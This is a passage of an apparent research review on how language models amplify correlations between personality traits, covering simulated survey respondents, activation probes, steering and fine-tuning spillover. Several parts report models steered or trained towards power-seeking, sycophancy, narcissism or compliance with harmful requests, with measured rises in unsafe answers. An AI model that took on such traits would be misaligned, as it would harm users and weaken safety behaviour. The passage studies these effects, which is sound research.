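| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.15 |

An ideal prediction of the average answer would remove the remainder and leave the first part at about 0.19. In both models, the remainder shrank, but the first part more than doubled. The models therefore exaggerated the differences between profiles and reduced the differences between people with the same profile. Either change can strengthen correlations. The exaggeration would be expected if a model stretched people's positions along a shared direction, although Suchecki and Florès did not examine activations.

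The experiments suggest a simpler mechanism, in which the models rely too much on the attribute closest in meaning to the question. For example, caring about nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about personal responsibility for climate change, compared with 25% in people's answers. If one value affects the answers to many questions this way, those answers will be correlated.

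The models' answers also have fewer effective dimensions than people's. The participation ratio of the 15 answers was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. The formula linking this ratio to the average squared correlation gives a typical correlation between two questions of about 0.20 for people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. The similarity to the participation ratio of 5.16 for Qwen's trait directions is a coincidence, because that figure describes 385 directions in activation space rather than answers to 15 questions.

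Random error could explain some of this difference. If Gemini's answers contained no error, people's answers would need a reliability of about 0.53 for error alone to account for their weaker correlations, which is low but perhaps not absurd for single questions. Attributes also predict people's answers much less well than GPT-5-mini's. Suchecki and Florès calculate that, for error to explain that gap, human reliability would have to be only about 0.22 on a typical question.

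### Other simulated respondents

Several other studies of simulated respondents have found the same tendency. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of such studies, describes a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5 took a moral values questionnaire 1,000 times. The correlations between moral domains were too strong.

In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) had models answer as professional philosophers. The simulated philosophers disagreed too little, partly because the models gave specialists in the same field very similar views. Bang and colleagues add that the simulated philosophers' answers were too strongly correlated across questions, and that further training only partly fixed this.

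Models also understate some relations. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, used models to simulate people's reactions to misinformation and found that they overstated the link between believing a false story and sharing it. The models gave too much weight to attitudes and behaviour and little weight to information about each person's social network. Removing random error should strengthen all real relations, so it cannot explain why some became weaker. The pattern fits better with models weighting facts by their own assumptions about which ones matter.

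Exaggeration can also create relations that are absent in the human data. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered questionnaires about organisational change, engagement and performance at work. Seven indirect effects, in which one variable appears to influence another through a third, were not statistically significant in the human data, but four of them were significant in the simulated data.

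### Seven questionnaires and fourteen models

Hsu and colleagues tested whether structural amplification depends on starting from the Big Five. They used each of their seven questionnaires in turn as the source, giving a model one student's answers to it and having the model predict that student's answers to the other six. They did this for all 272 students and all 14 models, always taking the model's most probable answer.

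Small models weakened the correlations, and larger ones exaggerated them. Among the post-trained models, the slope was 0.52 for Qwen with 0.5 billion parameters, 0.85 for Llama with 3 billion and 1.53 for Qwen with 14 billion. On average, the slopes of post-trained models were 0.22 higher than those of their base versions. In a check with 50 students, the slope of the largest Qwen model stayed above 1.3 when the questionnaires' names were removed or a chat format was used.

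The regression lines also had a positive intercept, with a median of 0.10, so traits that were unrelated in the students tended to have slightly positive correlations in the models. For example, with an intercept of 0.10 and a slope of 1.5, a human correlation of 0.30 would become 0.55, but −0.30 would become only −0.35. Removing random error cannot produce this shift, because it would leave a correlation of zero unchanged. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a tendency to agree with statements might contribute, but they did not test this.

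After the researchers corrected the human correlations for reliability, models with at least 7 billion parameters still had slopes between 1.19 and 1.39. They take this as evidence that noise filtering does not fully explain the exaggeration. The result depends heavily on which scales they include.

| Human scales in the corrected comparison | Pairs of scales | Slopes in the larger models |
|---|---|---|
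| All 16 subscales | 116–120 | 0.62–0.92 |
| Subscales with a reliability of at least 0.70 | 36 | 0.80–1.05 |
| Subscales with a reliability of at least 0.80 | 10 | 1.22–1.36 |
| The seven whole questionnaires | 21 | 1.19–1.39 |

Each Big Five trait in this study has only two questions, and the estimated reliability for agreeableness is 0.30. If two scales both had this reliability, correcting their correlation for unreliability would multiply it by 3.3. Hsu and colleagues argue that alpha underestimates the reliability of such short scales, so the correction makes the human correlations too strong and the models' slopes too low. This is a good reason to distrust the first row, but the second row leaves out the least reliable scales and still shows little or no exaggeration.

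One of the seven whole questionnaires contains all ten Big Five questions, and a single reliability for five different traits is hard to interpret. The corrected slopes are therefore weak evidence against noise filtering. The opinion surveys provide a better test because they measured consistency directly.

### What the activation probes measure

Hsu and colleagues also looked for exaggerated correlations in the activations of nine of the models. They again gave the model a student's answers to one questionnaire and a question from another, and recorded the activation just before the model answered. They trained a probe, a regression that predicts the student's real answer from the activation, and tested it on students left out of the training. The correlations between the probe's predicted scores give a slope to compare with the slope from the model's own answers.

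| Model | Slope from the probe | Slope from the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, post-trained | 1.47 | 0.52 |
| Llama 8B, base | 1.63 | 1.00 |
| Llama 8B, post-trained | 1.70 | 1.35 |
| Qwen 14B, base | 1.70 | 1.28 |
| Qwen 14B, post-trained | 1.77 | 1.53 |

Across the nine models, the probe slopes ranged from 1.38 to 1.77 and the answer slopes from 0.52 to 1.53. Hsu and colleagues use "readout attenuation" only as a label for the gap between the two measurements, not as a claim that small models contain exaggerated correlations and lose them when they produce an answer.

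The probe itself exaggerates correlations, which is one reason for caution. The researchers created artificial activations from scores with known correlations, added noise and ran the same analysis. With little noise, the slope was between 1.03 and 1.11, close to the correct value of 1. With heavy noise, it rose to between 1.39 and 1.56, although the true correlations had not changed. Noise makes the probe's predictions less specific to each scale, much as limited information does in an ordinary regression.

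The researchers estimated this inflation for each model and subtracted it. The remainder ranged from −0.09 for the post-trained Qwen 3B to 0.66 for the post-trained Qwen 14B, and it correlated at 0.88 with the answer slopes. The researchers acknowledge that the adjusted values are only approximate, because they based the inflation estimates on the reliability of each model's trait directions, which come from a different experiment.

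Rounding accounts for much of the gap. A probe can predict 3.4, while a model has to choose 3 or 4. When Hsu and colleagues rounded the probe's predictions to whole numbers, the average slope fell from 1.60 to 0.71, below the average of 1.01 for the models' own answers. For the post-trained Qwen 14B, the rounded slope was 0.97 and the answer slope was 1.53. After rounding, the exaggeration is larger in the answers than in the probe's predictions, which is the opposite of attenuation.

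The probe could also learn the correlations from the students' data instead of from the model. If the activation stores only the student's answers about loneliness, which are in the prompt, a probe trained on real answers can still learn how loneliness relates to life satisfaction, even if the model does not represent that relationship. The linear regression used by Liu and colleagues had no access to a language model and still reached a slope of 1.55, near the middle of the probes' range.

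When Hsu and colleagues assigned activations to the wrong students, the slope for the post-trained Llama 8B fell from 1.70 to 0.25. This confirms that the activations contain information about each student, but that information could just be the answers in the prompt. Training a regression directly on those answers would show how much the activations add.

### From geometry to exaggerated answers

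If shared trait directions cause structural amplification, a model's geometry should predict how much it exaggerates correlations between traits. Hsu and colleagues compared each model's answer slope with its geometry score, the Mantel correlation between its trait directions and the students' answers. Across all 14 models, the slope and the score had a correlation of 0.68, or 0.69 after controlling for model size. The correlation was 0.90 among the seven post-trained models and 0.17 among the seven base models.

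The correlation of 0.90 depends mostly on the difference between two groups of models. The four smaller post-trained models had geometry scores near zero and slopes below 1, while the three larger ones were higher on both measures. Any ability that improves between these sizes, such as keeping track of a long list of answers, could produce the same result. The 14 models also come from only two families, so they provide less evidence than 14 unrelated models would.

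The correlation of 0.17 is just as hard to interpret, because no base model had a geometry score above 0.14 and the scores therefore varied too little to predict much. With seven models in each group, the difference between 0.90 and 0.17 was not statistically significant (p = 0.064).

The base version of Qwen 14B may be a counterexample, with a slope of 1.28 but a geometry score of only 0.13. If that score is accurate, a model can exaggerate human correlations even when its trait directions aren't arranged like human traits. But the score may be too low, since nobody checked that the base models' text expressed the traits.

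A more basic problem is that the geometry score, like any Mantel correlation, doesn't depend on the size of the cosines, so it doesn't measure how much the directions overlap. It also doesn't measure how much activations for different people vary along a shared direction.

For the post-trained Qwen 14B, Hsu and colleagues report that regressing the cosines between trait directions on the human correlations gives a slope of 0.77, about half the slope of 1.53 in the model's answers. Noise in the trait directions reduces the cosines. If the directions have a reliability of about 0.6, the slope without noise would be roughly 1.3. The cosines could therefore be weaker or stronger than the human correlations, depending on the amount of noise, which is only roughly estimated.

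Nobody has shown that trait directions mediate structural amplification, meaning that models exaggerate correlations in their answers through these directions. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results, including their exploratory steering runs. Researchers could test for mediation directly by removing the shared variation and checking whether the slope falls towards 1. They would also need to remove an equal amount of variation along random directions for comparison.

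## Steering experiments that push one trait and measure the others

The evidence so far, such as angles between directions and correlations between answers, shows what varies together but not what causes it. Steering is an intervention in which the researcher chooses the direction and size of the push, so a consistent change in a second trait must come from that push. If overlap between directions makes traits move together, the change in the second trait should have the same sign as the cosine between the two directions and grow with it. Kozlowski and Boutyline found this pattern in ratings of single words. Tests on a model's own personality are fewer and less direct.

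### Steering towards nervousness and measuring carelessness

*PERSONA* tests one pair of overlapping traits, nervous and careless, whose directions have a cosine of 0.601. The researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B along the nervous direction alone, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 100 for both traits. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment in which they steered along the careless direction.

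| Steering strength | Nervousness, steering nervous | Carelessness, steering nervous | Carelessness, steering careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| +1 | 45.6 | 10.5 | 83.8 |
| +2 | 96.8 | 18.2 | 96.2 |

Carelessness rose and fell with nervousness, as predicted. But if the two directions are equally long, the effect was much smaller than predicted. Two units of nervous would then contain 1.2 units of careless, and one unit of careless is enough to produce a carelessness score of 83.8. The predicted score is therefore above 83.8, while the actual score was 18.2.

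The scale may explain part of the gap, because a small push has little visible effect on a rare behaviour. The theory of Bigelow and colleagues suggests converting the scores to log-odds, which means treating them as percentages. Steering nervous then changes carelessness by 0.28, 0.27 and 0.30 times as much as steering careless does, at strengths of −1, +1 and +2. The ratio is steady, but it is only half the cosine. The steadiness may also be a coincidence, since a judge's score isn't a probability and the careless direction doesn't raise the log-odds linearly.

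The nervous direction could also be shorter than the careless one, so each unit of steering would change the activations less. *PERSONA* doesn't give the lengths, but steering careless and measuring nervousness would reveal such a difference. If length explains the shortfall, the product of the two ratios should equal the square of the cosine, so steering careless should change nervousness about 1.3 times as much as steering nervous does. A much lower ratio would suggest that later layers detect these traits along directions that overlap less than the steering directions.

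Spillover from two directions seemed to be additive. Steering towards inventive raised carelessness by 0.7 points, steering towards nervous raised it by 7.7, and steering towards both raised it by 8.4, exactly the sum. This was an easy test because inventive contributed so little. Combining nervous with outgoing would be a harder test, since both directions have cosines above 0.6 with careless.

In another experiment, the researchers held outgoing at a strength of 1 and varied compassionate from −1 to 2. At layer 20, agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. *PERSONA* presents this as evidence that the traits are causally independent. But the researchers chose a pair they already considered close to orthogonal, so the shared-direction account also predicts little spillover.

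### Ceilings, layers and judges

Calm and dependable, the pair with the largest cosine in *PERSONA* (0.751), would be a better test, but the unsteered model already scores 96.1 for calm and 93.5 for dependable, so steering toward either trait can hardly raise the other. Measuring dependability while steering away from calm would be more informative because both scores have more room to fall. At a strength of −1, steering each trait directly lowers calm to 54.8 and dependable to 68.9.

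The choice of layer matters as much. At a strength of 1, steering towards careless gave a carelessness score of 15.6 at layer 15, 84.4 at layer 20 and 17.5 at layer 25. A study that steered only at layer 15 could find little spillover because the directions have little effect there.

Judges can create spillover that isn't in the text. A judge that scores an answer well overall may rate it as kind, reliable and calm all at once, much like the halo effect in people. *PERSONA* compared its judge with three human experts on 200 answers and found an average correlation of 0.91. However, the raters scored each answer on only one trait, so the comparison shows that the judge can identify the intended trait but doesn't test whether it can keep traits apart. One could test this by editing an answer to change only one trait and checking whether the judge's other scores move.

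*PERSONA* also measured a side effect that doesn't depend on personality ratings, the rate of unsafe answers to the harmful requests in AdvBench, a safety benchmark. The rate was 25.3% without steering, 29.1% when steering towards careless and 21.1% when steering towards nervous. If the researchers used all 520 requests in the benchmark, the eight-point gap between the two steered rates is about three times its standard error. The careless and nervous directions overlap strongly, but the component they share pushes the same way in both cases, so their opposite effects must come from what they don't share.

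Comparing opposite pushes of the same size also helps separate a trait's effect from general damage. Bhandari and colleagues tested Ministral-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. The model's accuracy was 83% without steering, 75% when steered towards high agreeableness and 84% when steered equally far towards low agreeableness, so the size of the push alone can't explain the loss.

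### Making the directions orthogonal

If overlap causes spillover, removing the overlap should reduce the spillover. When Bhandari and colleagues made the directions orthogonal, the traits became more independent but steering became weaker. They give no figures for either change. They believe that some traits rely on shared structure that the model needs to respond coherently.

Their published cosines allow a rough estimate of how much weaker the push should become. Suppose one removes from each direction everything it shares with the other four, then rescales it to its original length. The same step would keep the following share of its push on the intended trait:

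| Trait | Push kept |
|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 83% |
| Agreeableness | 81% |
| Neuroticism | 72% |
| Extraversion | 66% |
| Openness | 65% |

Steps 1.2 to 1.5 times as large would make up the difference, but they may lower fluency too much, because Bhandari and colleagues had already chosen the largest strength that kept average fluency at about 3.5 out of 5 or higher.

They also tried to separate just agreeableness and openness, and steering again became much weaker, which this arithmetic can't easily explain. With the published cosine of 0.373, the separated direction should keep 93% of its push. If the steering strength was the same, a large drop suggests that the shared component affects behaviour more than its length implies. However, the cosines come from a single unnamed model, so the overlap may have been larger in whichever model they used for this test.

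The procedure itself may have produced poor directions. Before steering, the researchers project the five trait directions onto a few principal components, apparently three, judging by their figures. A three-dimensional space has room for only three directions at right angles to each other, so making all five orthogonal would reduce at least two to zero. The published cosines must describe the directions before this projection, because they come from five independent vectors. If the researchers made the directions orthogonal after the projection, steering had to fail for some traits, regardless of the model.

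As a compromise, Bhandari and colleagues separated only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. In the published table, this applies to extraversion and openness (0.682) and, if the rule ignores signs, to agreeableness and neuroticism (−0.554). All other pairs keep their overlap, including neuroticism and openness (−0.479). The researchers don't report how much this compromise reduces spillover.

One could test whether the shared component is necessary by steering with it alone and with the trait-specific remainder alone, at equal vector lengths and equal output fluency. If the shared component raised the scores for several traits while the remainder had little effect, either the traits would depend on shared mechanisms or the judge's scores would reflect a general quality. If the remainder worked well at a large enough steering strength, the original loss of effect from removing the shared component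 would have come from weaker steering.

Keeping activations within the model's usual range may also matter. Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, found that steering strongly toward a single harmful trait made models incoherent. To combine several such traits, they projected each direction onto a subspace estimated from the model's ordinary activations, which preserved more coherence. An orthogonalised direction that fails might therefore work better if it is projected in the same way.

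Choosing trait directions that already overlap little may reduce control over the traits. *The Steerable Self* compares ways of steering the Big Five in small Llama models. Adding the difference between average activations raised judge scores by about 25% at the best layer, and subtracting it lowered them, while steering along probe directions had no reliable effect. The regression directions in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* overlap little, but they may also steer less reliably.

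Strong steering also makes spillover hard to recognise. In one sample, Bhandari and colleagues steered Llama towards low conscientiousness and asked how it would approach an essay for a test. The answer moved from copying something online to playing video games, then to complaints about failing and being unable to think. It reads as anxious as well as careless, which fits the cosine of −0.411 between the conscientiousness and neuroticism directions. But its grammar also breaks down, so some of the apparent distress could be damage from the strong steering. Fluency for this trait and model averaged 3.4, slightly below the researchers' minimum. The fluency prompt printed in the paper asks for a personality rating instead, so it is unclear how the judge assessed fluency.

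### A matrix of steering effects

Hsu and colleagues measured many pairs of traits without using a judge. In an exploratory experiment, they steered the post-trained Llama 8B along one direction for each of their 16 subscales while it answered questionnaire items. They calculated its average answer from the probabilities it gave to the options, then measured how much this average changed per unit of steering. This produced a 16-by-16 matrix with a row for each steering direction and a column for each subscale measured.

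Before comparing this matrix with the students' correlations, they removed general effects with the formula

specific effect = effect − row average − column average + overall average

Suppose direction A raises the answers on two subscales by 5 and 3 points, and direction B raises them by 3 and 1. Direction A is stronger than B, and the first subscale is easier to move than the second, but neither direction has a special link with either subscale. If we subtract each direction's average and each subscale's average from these changes, then add back the overall average, all four specific effects are zero. The subscale averages, 4 and 2 points, correspond to drift. Without this step, a tendency to choose higher numbers on every question could look like a shared personality factor.

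The formula can also remove a real shared factor. If all 16 traits had the same loading on one factor, steering any of them would move all the others equally, and the subtraction would remove this effect entirely. The test therefore detects only how spillover differs between pairs of traits.

After this correction, the steering effects had a Mantel correlation of 0.28 with the correlations in the students' scores (p = 0.009), so the two matrices share about 8% of their variance. Hsu and colleagues had found the directions for these runs by regression, using the students' real scores. Scales that correlate across students can get similar regression weights, so the directions may already have contained some of the human pattern.

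Directions from contrasting prompts avoid this problem because they don't use the students' scores. With these, the correlation was weaker, at 0.14 (p = 0.216). Only nine of the directions were reliable enough to include, which left 36 pairs instead of 120, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect and doesn't contradict the other result.

A second run on Llama 8B, however, gave a weaker match, and the strongest matches came from the post-trained 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models, which had shown almost no human-like arrangement of trait directions. If that arrangement caused the pattern of spillover, the models with the clearest arrangement should also have had the clearest spillover.

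Hsu and colleagues averaged the effect of steering trait A on trait B with the effect of steering B on A, so their test can't detect one-way spillover. They also compared the effects with human trait correlations rather than with the cosines between the steering directions. Comparing the effects with the cosines would test the shared-direction account more directly and needs only data they already have.

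### Steering two traits at once

Traits can also interfere when a researcher pushes two at once. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* examines 53 traits in two models and calls a trait "natural" if it scores at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gains no more than 10 points from it. A "steerable" trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10. The researchers steered Qwen3-8B at layer 20 along both directions in each of the 171 pairs formed by 19 general traits, then compared each trait's score with its score when steered alone.

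| Pair | Both traits survive | One is suppressed | Both are suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

A trait counts as suppressed if it loses more than 20 points. No pair that included a natural trait had both traits suppressed, and the paper describes natural traits as anchors. Loquacious and conscientious, for instance, combined well with many other traits, while angry, impolite and sarcastic were often in pairs where both traits fell.

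The anchor pattern depends on few traits. Only three of the 19 are natural, and each of the 51 pairs in the first two rows includes at least one of them. Their scores also start high, so they depend less on the push that the second direction may disrupt. The loquaciousness score might stay high even when the text is incoherent, since rambling text is still long.

Pairs in which both traits fell had the highest average cosine, 0.24, compared with 0.13 for pairs in which both survived and −0.02 for pairs in which only one was suppressed. This is not what we would expect if overlap made traits reinforce each other. For example, angry and evil suppressed each other, as did evil and sarcastic, even though these traits ought to go well together.

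The total dose is a possible explanation. The researchers steered each trait at a strength of 2.5, the highest they had used for single traits. If two directions are equally long and have a cosine of 0.24, adding both at that strength moves the activations by about 3.9 times the length of one direction. That may be too far for the model to express either trait clearly. If so, overlap would make the problem worse, because the more two directions point the same way, the longer their sum. Even one direction can overshoot, as when steering the other model, gpt-oss-20b, towards humour lowered its humour score by an average of 27 points.

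The researchers didn't steer with random vectors of the same length. That control would show how much of the interference comes from steering strength alone. Repeating the pairs at lower strengths would also help test this. If angry and evil reinforced each other at low strength but collapsed at high strength, their directions would be compatible and the collapse would be due to the steering strength.

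These experiments test how traits combine, which isn't quite the same as spillover. When the researchers push both traits, we can't tell from the scores what either push alone would have done to the other trait. Scoring the answers from each single-trait run on all 19 traits would give 342 off-target effects, enough to test whether cosines predict their size, sign and symmetry.

### Rated traits and actual choices

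Trait scores can be misleading even without a halo effect, because a model may change its tone more than its decisions. Sun and Zhang measured both in their game experiments. In the Apology Game, the model has cost another player $100 and decides how much compensation to pay. As they increased altruism steering from 0 to 5, the judge's altruism ratings tripled but the payments rose by only 50%. Some of this gap may come from incoherence, since at high strengths the model's stated reasons sometimes didn't match its choices.

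The judge's ratings and the model's choices diverged most clearly at lower strengths, with the forgiveness direction. In a Trust Game after an earlier betrayal, the model decides how much money to risk on the player who betrayed it. Without steering, its responses tended to express sympathy for that player and point to the possible gains. With strong forgiveness steering, they discussed rebuilding confidence and recommended a cautious transfer of about $30. The judge rated this as highly forgiving, although the choice was less forgiving than without steering.

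This could be spillover that trait ratings miss. Forgiving text may often describe people repairing trust slowly, so a direction built from it could contain both caution and goodwill. Scoring the answers for caution too would test this.

Sun and Zhang also tested whether a model's own altruism and its expectations of others share a direction. They built a separate direction for expecting altruism and asked the model to predict how much another player would give it. Steering along the expectations direction changed these predictions more, and more consistently in the intended way, than steering along the original altruism direction, so the two directions are at least partly distinct. Measuring how the expectations direction affects the model's own generosity would show whether an agent can become more trusting without also becoming more giving.

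## Training experiments that instil one trait and measure the others

Steering adds a direction the researcher chose, whereas training changes whatever weights help the model produce the desired text. A model could therefore acquire a trait through training without moving along the steering direction. If training one trait also changed others in the pattern that the angles between their directions predict, the shared dimensions would be more than a side effect of steering.

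### A spillover matrix for 24 traits

Hunter and colleagues measured spillover among 24 traits in three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The traits range from narcissism, spitefulness and power-seeking to agreeableness, cooperation and caring about animals. The researchers used up to four methods to strengthen each trait:

- a system prompt, which is a standing instruction at the start of a conversation
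- eight example answers in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate 50 example answers
- reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a judge rewards those that show the trait

After each run, they scored the model on all 24 traits with at least 100 new questions per trait. This gives a 24-by-24 matrix of effects for each method and model. Beforehand, they removed or rewrote questions whose example answers also differed on several other traits, which should reduce spillover that comes from the texts alone.

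The judge scores each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers convert these scores to log-odds, which keeps changes in rare traits visible, and average them over the questions. Spillover is the change in this average, divided by the standard deviation of the trait's log-odds across questions and versions of the model.

The researchers excluded 24 of 240 runs because the intended trait barely changed. Under supervised fine-tuning, most of these failures involved traits such as agreeableness and caring about the user, which post-trained models may already show strongly. The remaining runs therefore provide more evidence about harsh and self-aggrandising traits than about kind ones.

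In a typical successful run, the other traits moved 0.27 times as much as the intended one, counting increases and decreases alike. The ratio stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method and model family. Overlapping directions could plausibly produce an effect of this size, since the Big Five directions of Bhandari and colleagues have an average absolute cosine of 0.39. But the two sets of traits differ, and random error raises an average of absolute changes even when no trait has moved.

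Hunter and colleagues then ran a factor analysis, which looks for common factors behind correlations, on 19 of the traits. They treated each prompted or trained version of a model as one person taking a personality test. Three factors emerged:

- narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy
- agreeableness and care for the user, as opposed to punitiveness and spitefulness
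- honesty and humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics

The factors account for about half of the variance, so much of the behaviour is specific to particular traits. The factors were nearly the same in all three models. Psychologists compare factors by the cosine between their lists of loadings, called congruence, and conventionally treat 0.85 or more as a match. Congruence between the models was at least 0.92, while in shuffled data it rarely exceeded 0.58. Some of this agreement could come from the experiment, because the models shared the same example answers and judge. The 14 to 18 fine-tuning runs per model, analysed alone, supported only one or two factors.

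### What predicts spillover

The researchers compared several ways of forecasting the spillover from supervised fine-tuning.

| Forecast | Correlation with measured spillover |
|---|---|
| The same training in the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| Drift | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best forecast | 0.35 |
| Training on neutral data | 0.34 |
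| Human trait correlations | 0.32 |
| Spillover in the opposite direction | 0.18 |

The result in the first row could come from either similar trait structure in the models or side effects of the shared example answers. The second row is better evidence for associations inside the model, because a system prompt contains no example answers. Instructing a model to be narcissistic changed its other traits in much the same way as training on narcissistic text did.

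None of these forecasts used measured trait directions. In one version of its forecast, Claude assumed that spillover follows the angles between trait directions, but it had to guess the angles, and this version was not among the best. The most direct training test of the shared-direction account therefore has yet to be done. It would compare a model's spillover matrix with the cosines between that model's trait directions before training.

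The forecast from human psychology was also partly a guess. Claude received a summary of published correlations, assigned each trait loadings on six human factors, and calculated the expected spillover from those loadings. The forecast's correlation with measured spillover was 0.32 overall and 0.41 for the pairs with the strongest links in people. The measured effects were smaller than forecast, with a slope of 0.45, but this doesn't contradict structural amplification because Claude chose the scale of the forecast.

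Some predictions based on the human pattern had the wrong direction. Training for cooperation lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each and raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, the opposite of what was predicted. Cooperating may often involve going along with what someone wants, which would explain the rise in compliance but not the drop in agreeableness and care.

### Drift towards the base model

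Hunter and colleagues calculate a trait's drift by averaging its changes over all the runs that targeted something else. Drift predicts spillover as accurately as a system prompt does. In Qwen3.5-9B, the typical run made the model care less about the user (−0.99), claim sentience more (+0.72) and refuse fewer harmful requests.

This drift is towards the base model. Across the 24 traits, it correlates at 0.88 with the difference between the base and post-trained versions of Qwen. The correlation is still 0.72 after controlling for each trait's starting level, so the drift isn't just a general movement towards the middle of the scale. Further training of almost any kind seems to undo some of the character that post-training gave the model. An assistant that loses several habits at once will appear to change in several related traits, even if the new training used none of those traits' directions.

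To measure the effect of training itself, the researchers fine-tuned each model on three datasets designed to teach no particular trait. These runs moved Qwen's traits about half as much as typical spillover did. Across traits and models, the changes correlated with drift at 0.46. Care about the user changed by −0.34, about a third of the drift.

The remaining drift could include the effect of a factor that the traits share. Most runs strengthened a trait, and the traits included narcissism, spitefulness, punitiveness, power-seeking and resource acquisition. If the directions for these traits share a component that reduces care for the user, averaging over the runs will include its effect in the drift. Runs that weaken traits could separate the two, because the effect of a shared component should reverse while real drift should keep its sign. Hunter and colleagues trained seven traits in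 both directions, which provides some data for this comparison.

Training can also move a model towards the traits of the model that wrote the training answers. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on answers that other models had written without any instruction about traits. The correlation between the changes in Llama's traits and the initial trait differences between Llama and the model that wrote the answers was 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini. For a Nemotron model it was 0.38, which was no better than chance.

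### Why spillover is often one-way

If the same directions both produce and detect traits, training trait A should change trait B about as much as training B changes A. Under supervised fine-tuning, this mostly doesn't happen. The two effects had a correlation of only 0.18, compared with 0.56 under reinforcement learning. For example, supervised fine-tuning for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but fine-tuning for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08.

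Drift accounts for some of the asymmetry. If every run lowers care for the user, training for risk-taking will lower it too, but training for care need not have a matching effect on risk-taking. Drift correlates with spillover at 0.58, so it predicts about a third of the variance. If the other two-thirds were perfectly symmetric, the correlation between one trait's effect on another and the reverse effect would still be about 0.66. Drift alone therefore can't explain a correlation as low as 0.18.

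Spillover may also be uneven because some training runs move the model further than others. If training for A moves the model twice as far as training for B, the spillover from A to B will be twice the spillover from B to A, even if the two traits share exactly the same direction. The researchers' scale adjusts for how much each trait's scores vary, but not for how far each run moved the model. Their reinforcement learning runs stopped once the trait reached a set level, which probably made the distances more equal.

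There is also a mathematical reason to expect more symmetry from reinforcement learning. A gradient is the direction in weight space that increases a quantity fastest. For a small training step,

effect of training A on B ≈ step size × (gradient of A's training objective · gradient of B's score)

In reinforcement learning, the objective for trait A is the judge's score for A. Swapping A and B leaves the product of their score gradients unchanged, so spillover should be symmetric. In supervised fine-tuning, the objective is to make 50 texts more likely. Texts that express narcissism may also be short, blunt or overconfident, and the model learns those features too. The gradient for the texts can therefore differ from the gradient for the trait's score, and the symmetry disappears.

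This derivation ignores the test questions, the optimiser and the size of real training runs, so it is only a rough guide. It also weakens symmetry as evidence for shared activation directions, because any overlap between the two gradients would produce symmetric spillover under reinforcement learning, wherever in the network the overlap arises.

### Activation shifts after training

In the earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues also measured how training changes activations. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B-Base on each of 24 traits, ran each copy on 50 neutral prompts, and calculated the average shift from the original model's activations at layer 31.

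About 52% of each shift's length lay along one direction common to all the traits. If the 24 shifts had been at right angles to each other, each would have had about 20% of its length along their average. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosines, from 0.09 to 0.84. This overlap is consistent with the strong drift in behaviour.

Removing the common direction did not reveal the expected trait structure. Some traits, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, appeared to be opposites in the behavioural scores, but the activation shifts for such pairs were no more opposed than those for random pairs (p = 0.68). Of the six behavioural factors in that version of the experiment, only empathy reappeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance.

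If training pushed the model along ordinary trait directions, opposite behaviours should have come from roughly opposite pushes. The result is evidence against this simple version of the geometric account. However, neutral prompts may do little to elicit the new trait, and imitation training teaches a shared style as well as a trait. The researchers also did not compare models trained towards opposite poles of the same trait. Studies of trained weights have made this comparison and found different results.

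### Trait structure in the weights

A low-rank adapter is a small set of additional weights that changes a model while its original weights stay fixed. "Low-rank" here describes the matrices inside each adapter, not the number of dimensions a collection of traits occupies. Subtracting the original weights from the trained ones gives a weight update, which researchers can treat as one long vector. *Personality Vector* (2025) makes such a vector for each Big Five trait and merges it into other models with an adjustable strength.

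*Persona Cartography* (2026) extends this approach to six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The effects of adapters that amplify or suppress each Big Five trait mostly grew steadily with adapter strength, and were approximately additive when adapters were combined. A separate search for factors in the models' ordinary conversations, which did not start from the Big Five, found four, labelled tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. A model's behaviour may therefore vary by default along different dimensions from those that appear when researchers train it on human trait words.

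A larger project, described in draft notes titled *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), trained 134 adapters for Qwen3.5-4B, one per personality adjective. For each adjective, another model wrote pairs of answers, with one answer expressing the adjective and the other its opposite. Training then made the first answer more likely relative to the second. All the adapters used the same 445 prompts, so differences in subject matter could not create the trait structure.

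Factor analysis of the weight updates found five factors, which the project calls warmth, competence, fearful withdrawal, arousal and imagination. Each resembles a Big Five trait, but the congruences are 0.41 to 0.68, well below the usual standard of 0.85. The number of factors is also uncertain, because a standard test supported nine under one assumption about the sample size and five under a more cautious one.

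Two control sets, each with 100 adapters, help show where the factors come from. In the first, the project swapped the preferred and rejected answers in half of each adjective's pairs. This left no factors, so training on the same texts produces them only when the preferred answers consistently favour one pole. In the second, the project kept the pairs intact but assigned them to the wrong adjectives. Eight factors appeared, but they matched the Big Five no better than chance. Restoring the correct names brought back the original factors, with congruences of 0.98 to 1.00. An adapter's position therefore depends on the content of its training data, not on its label.

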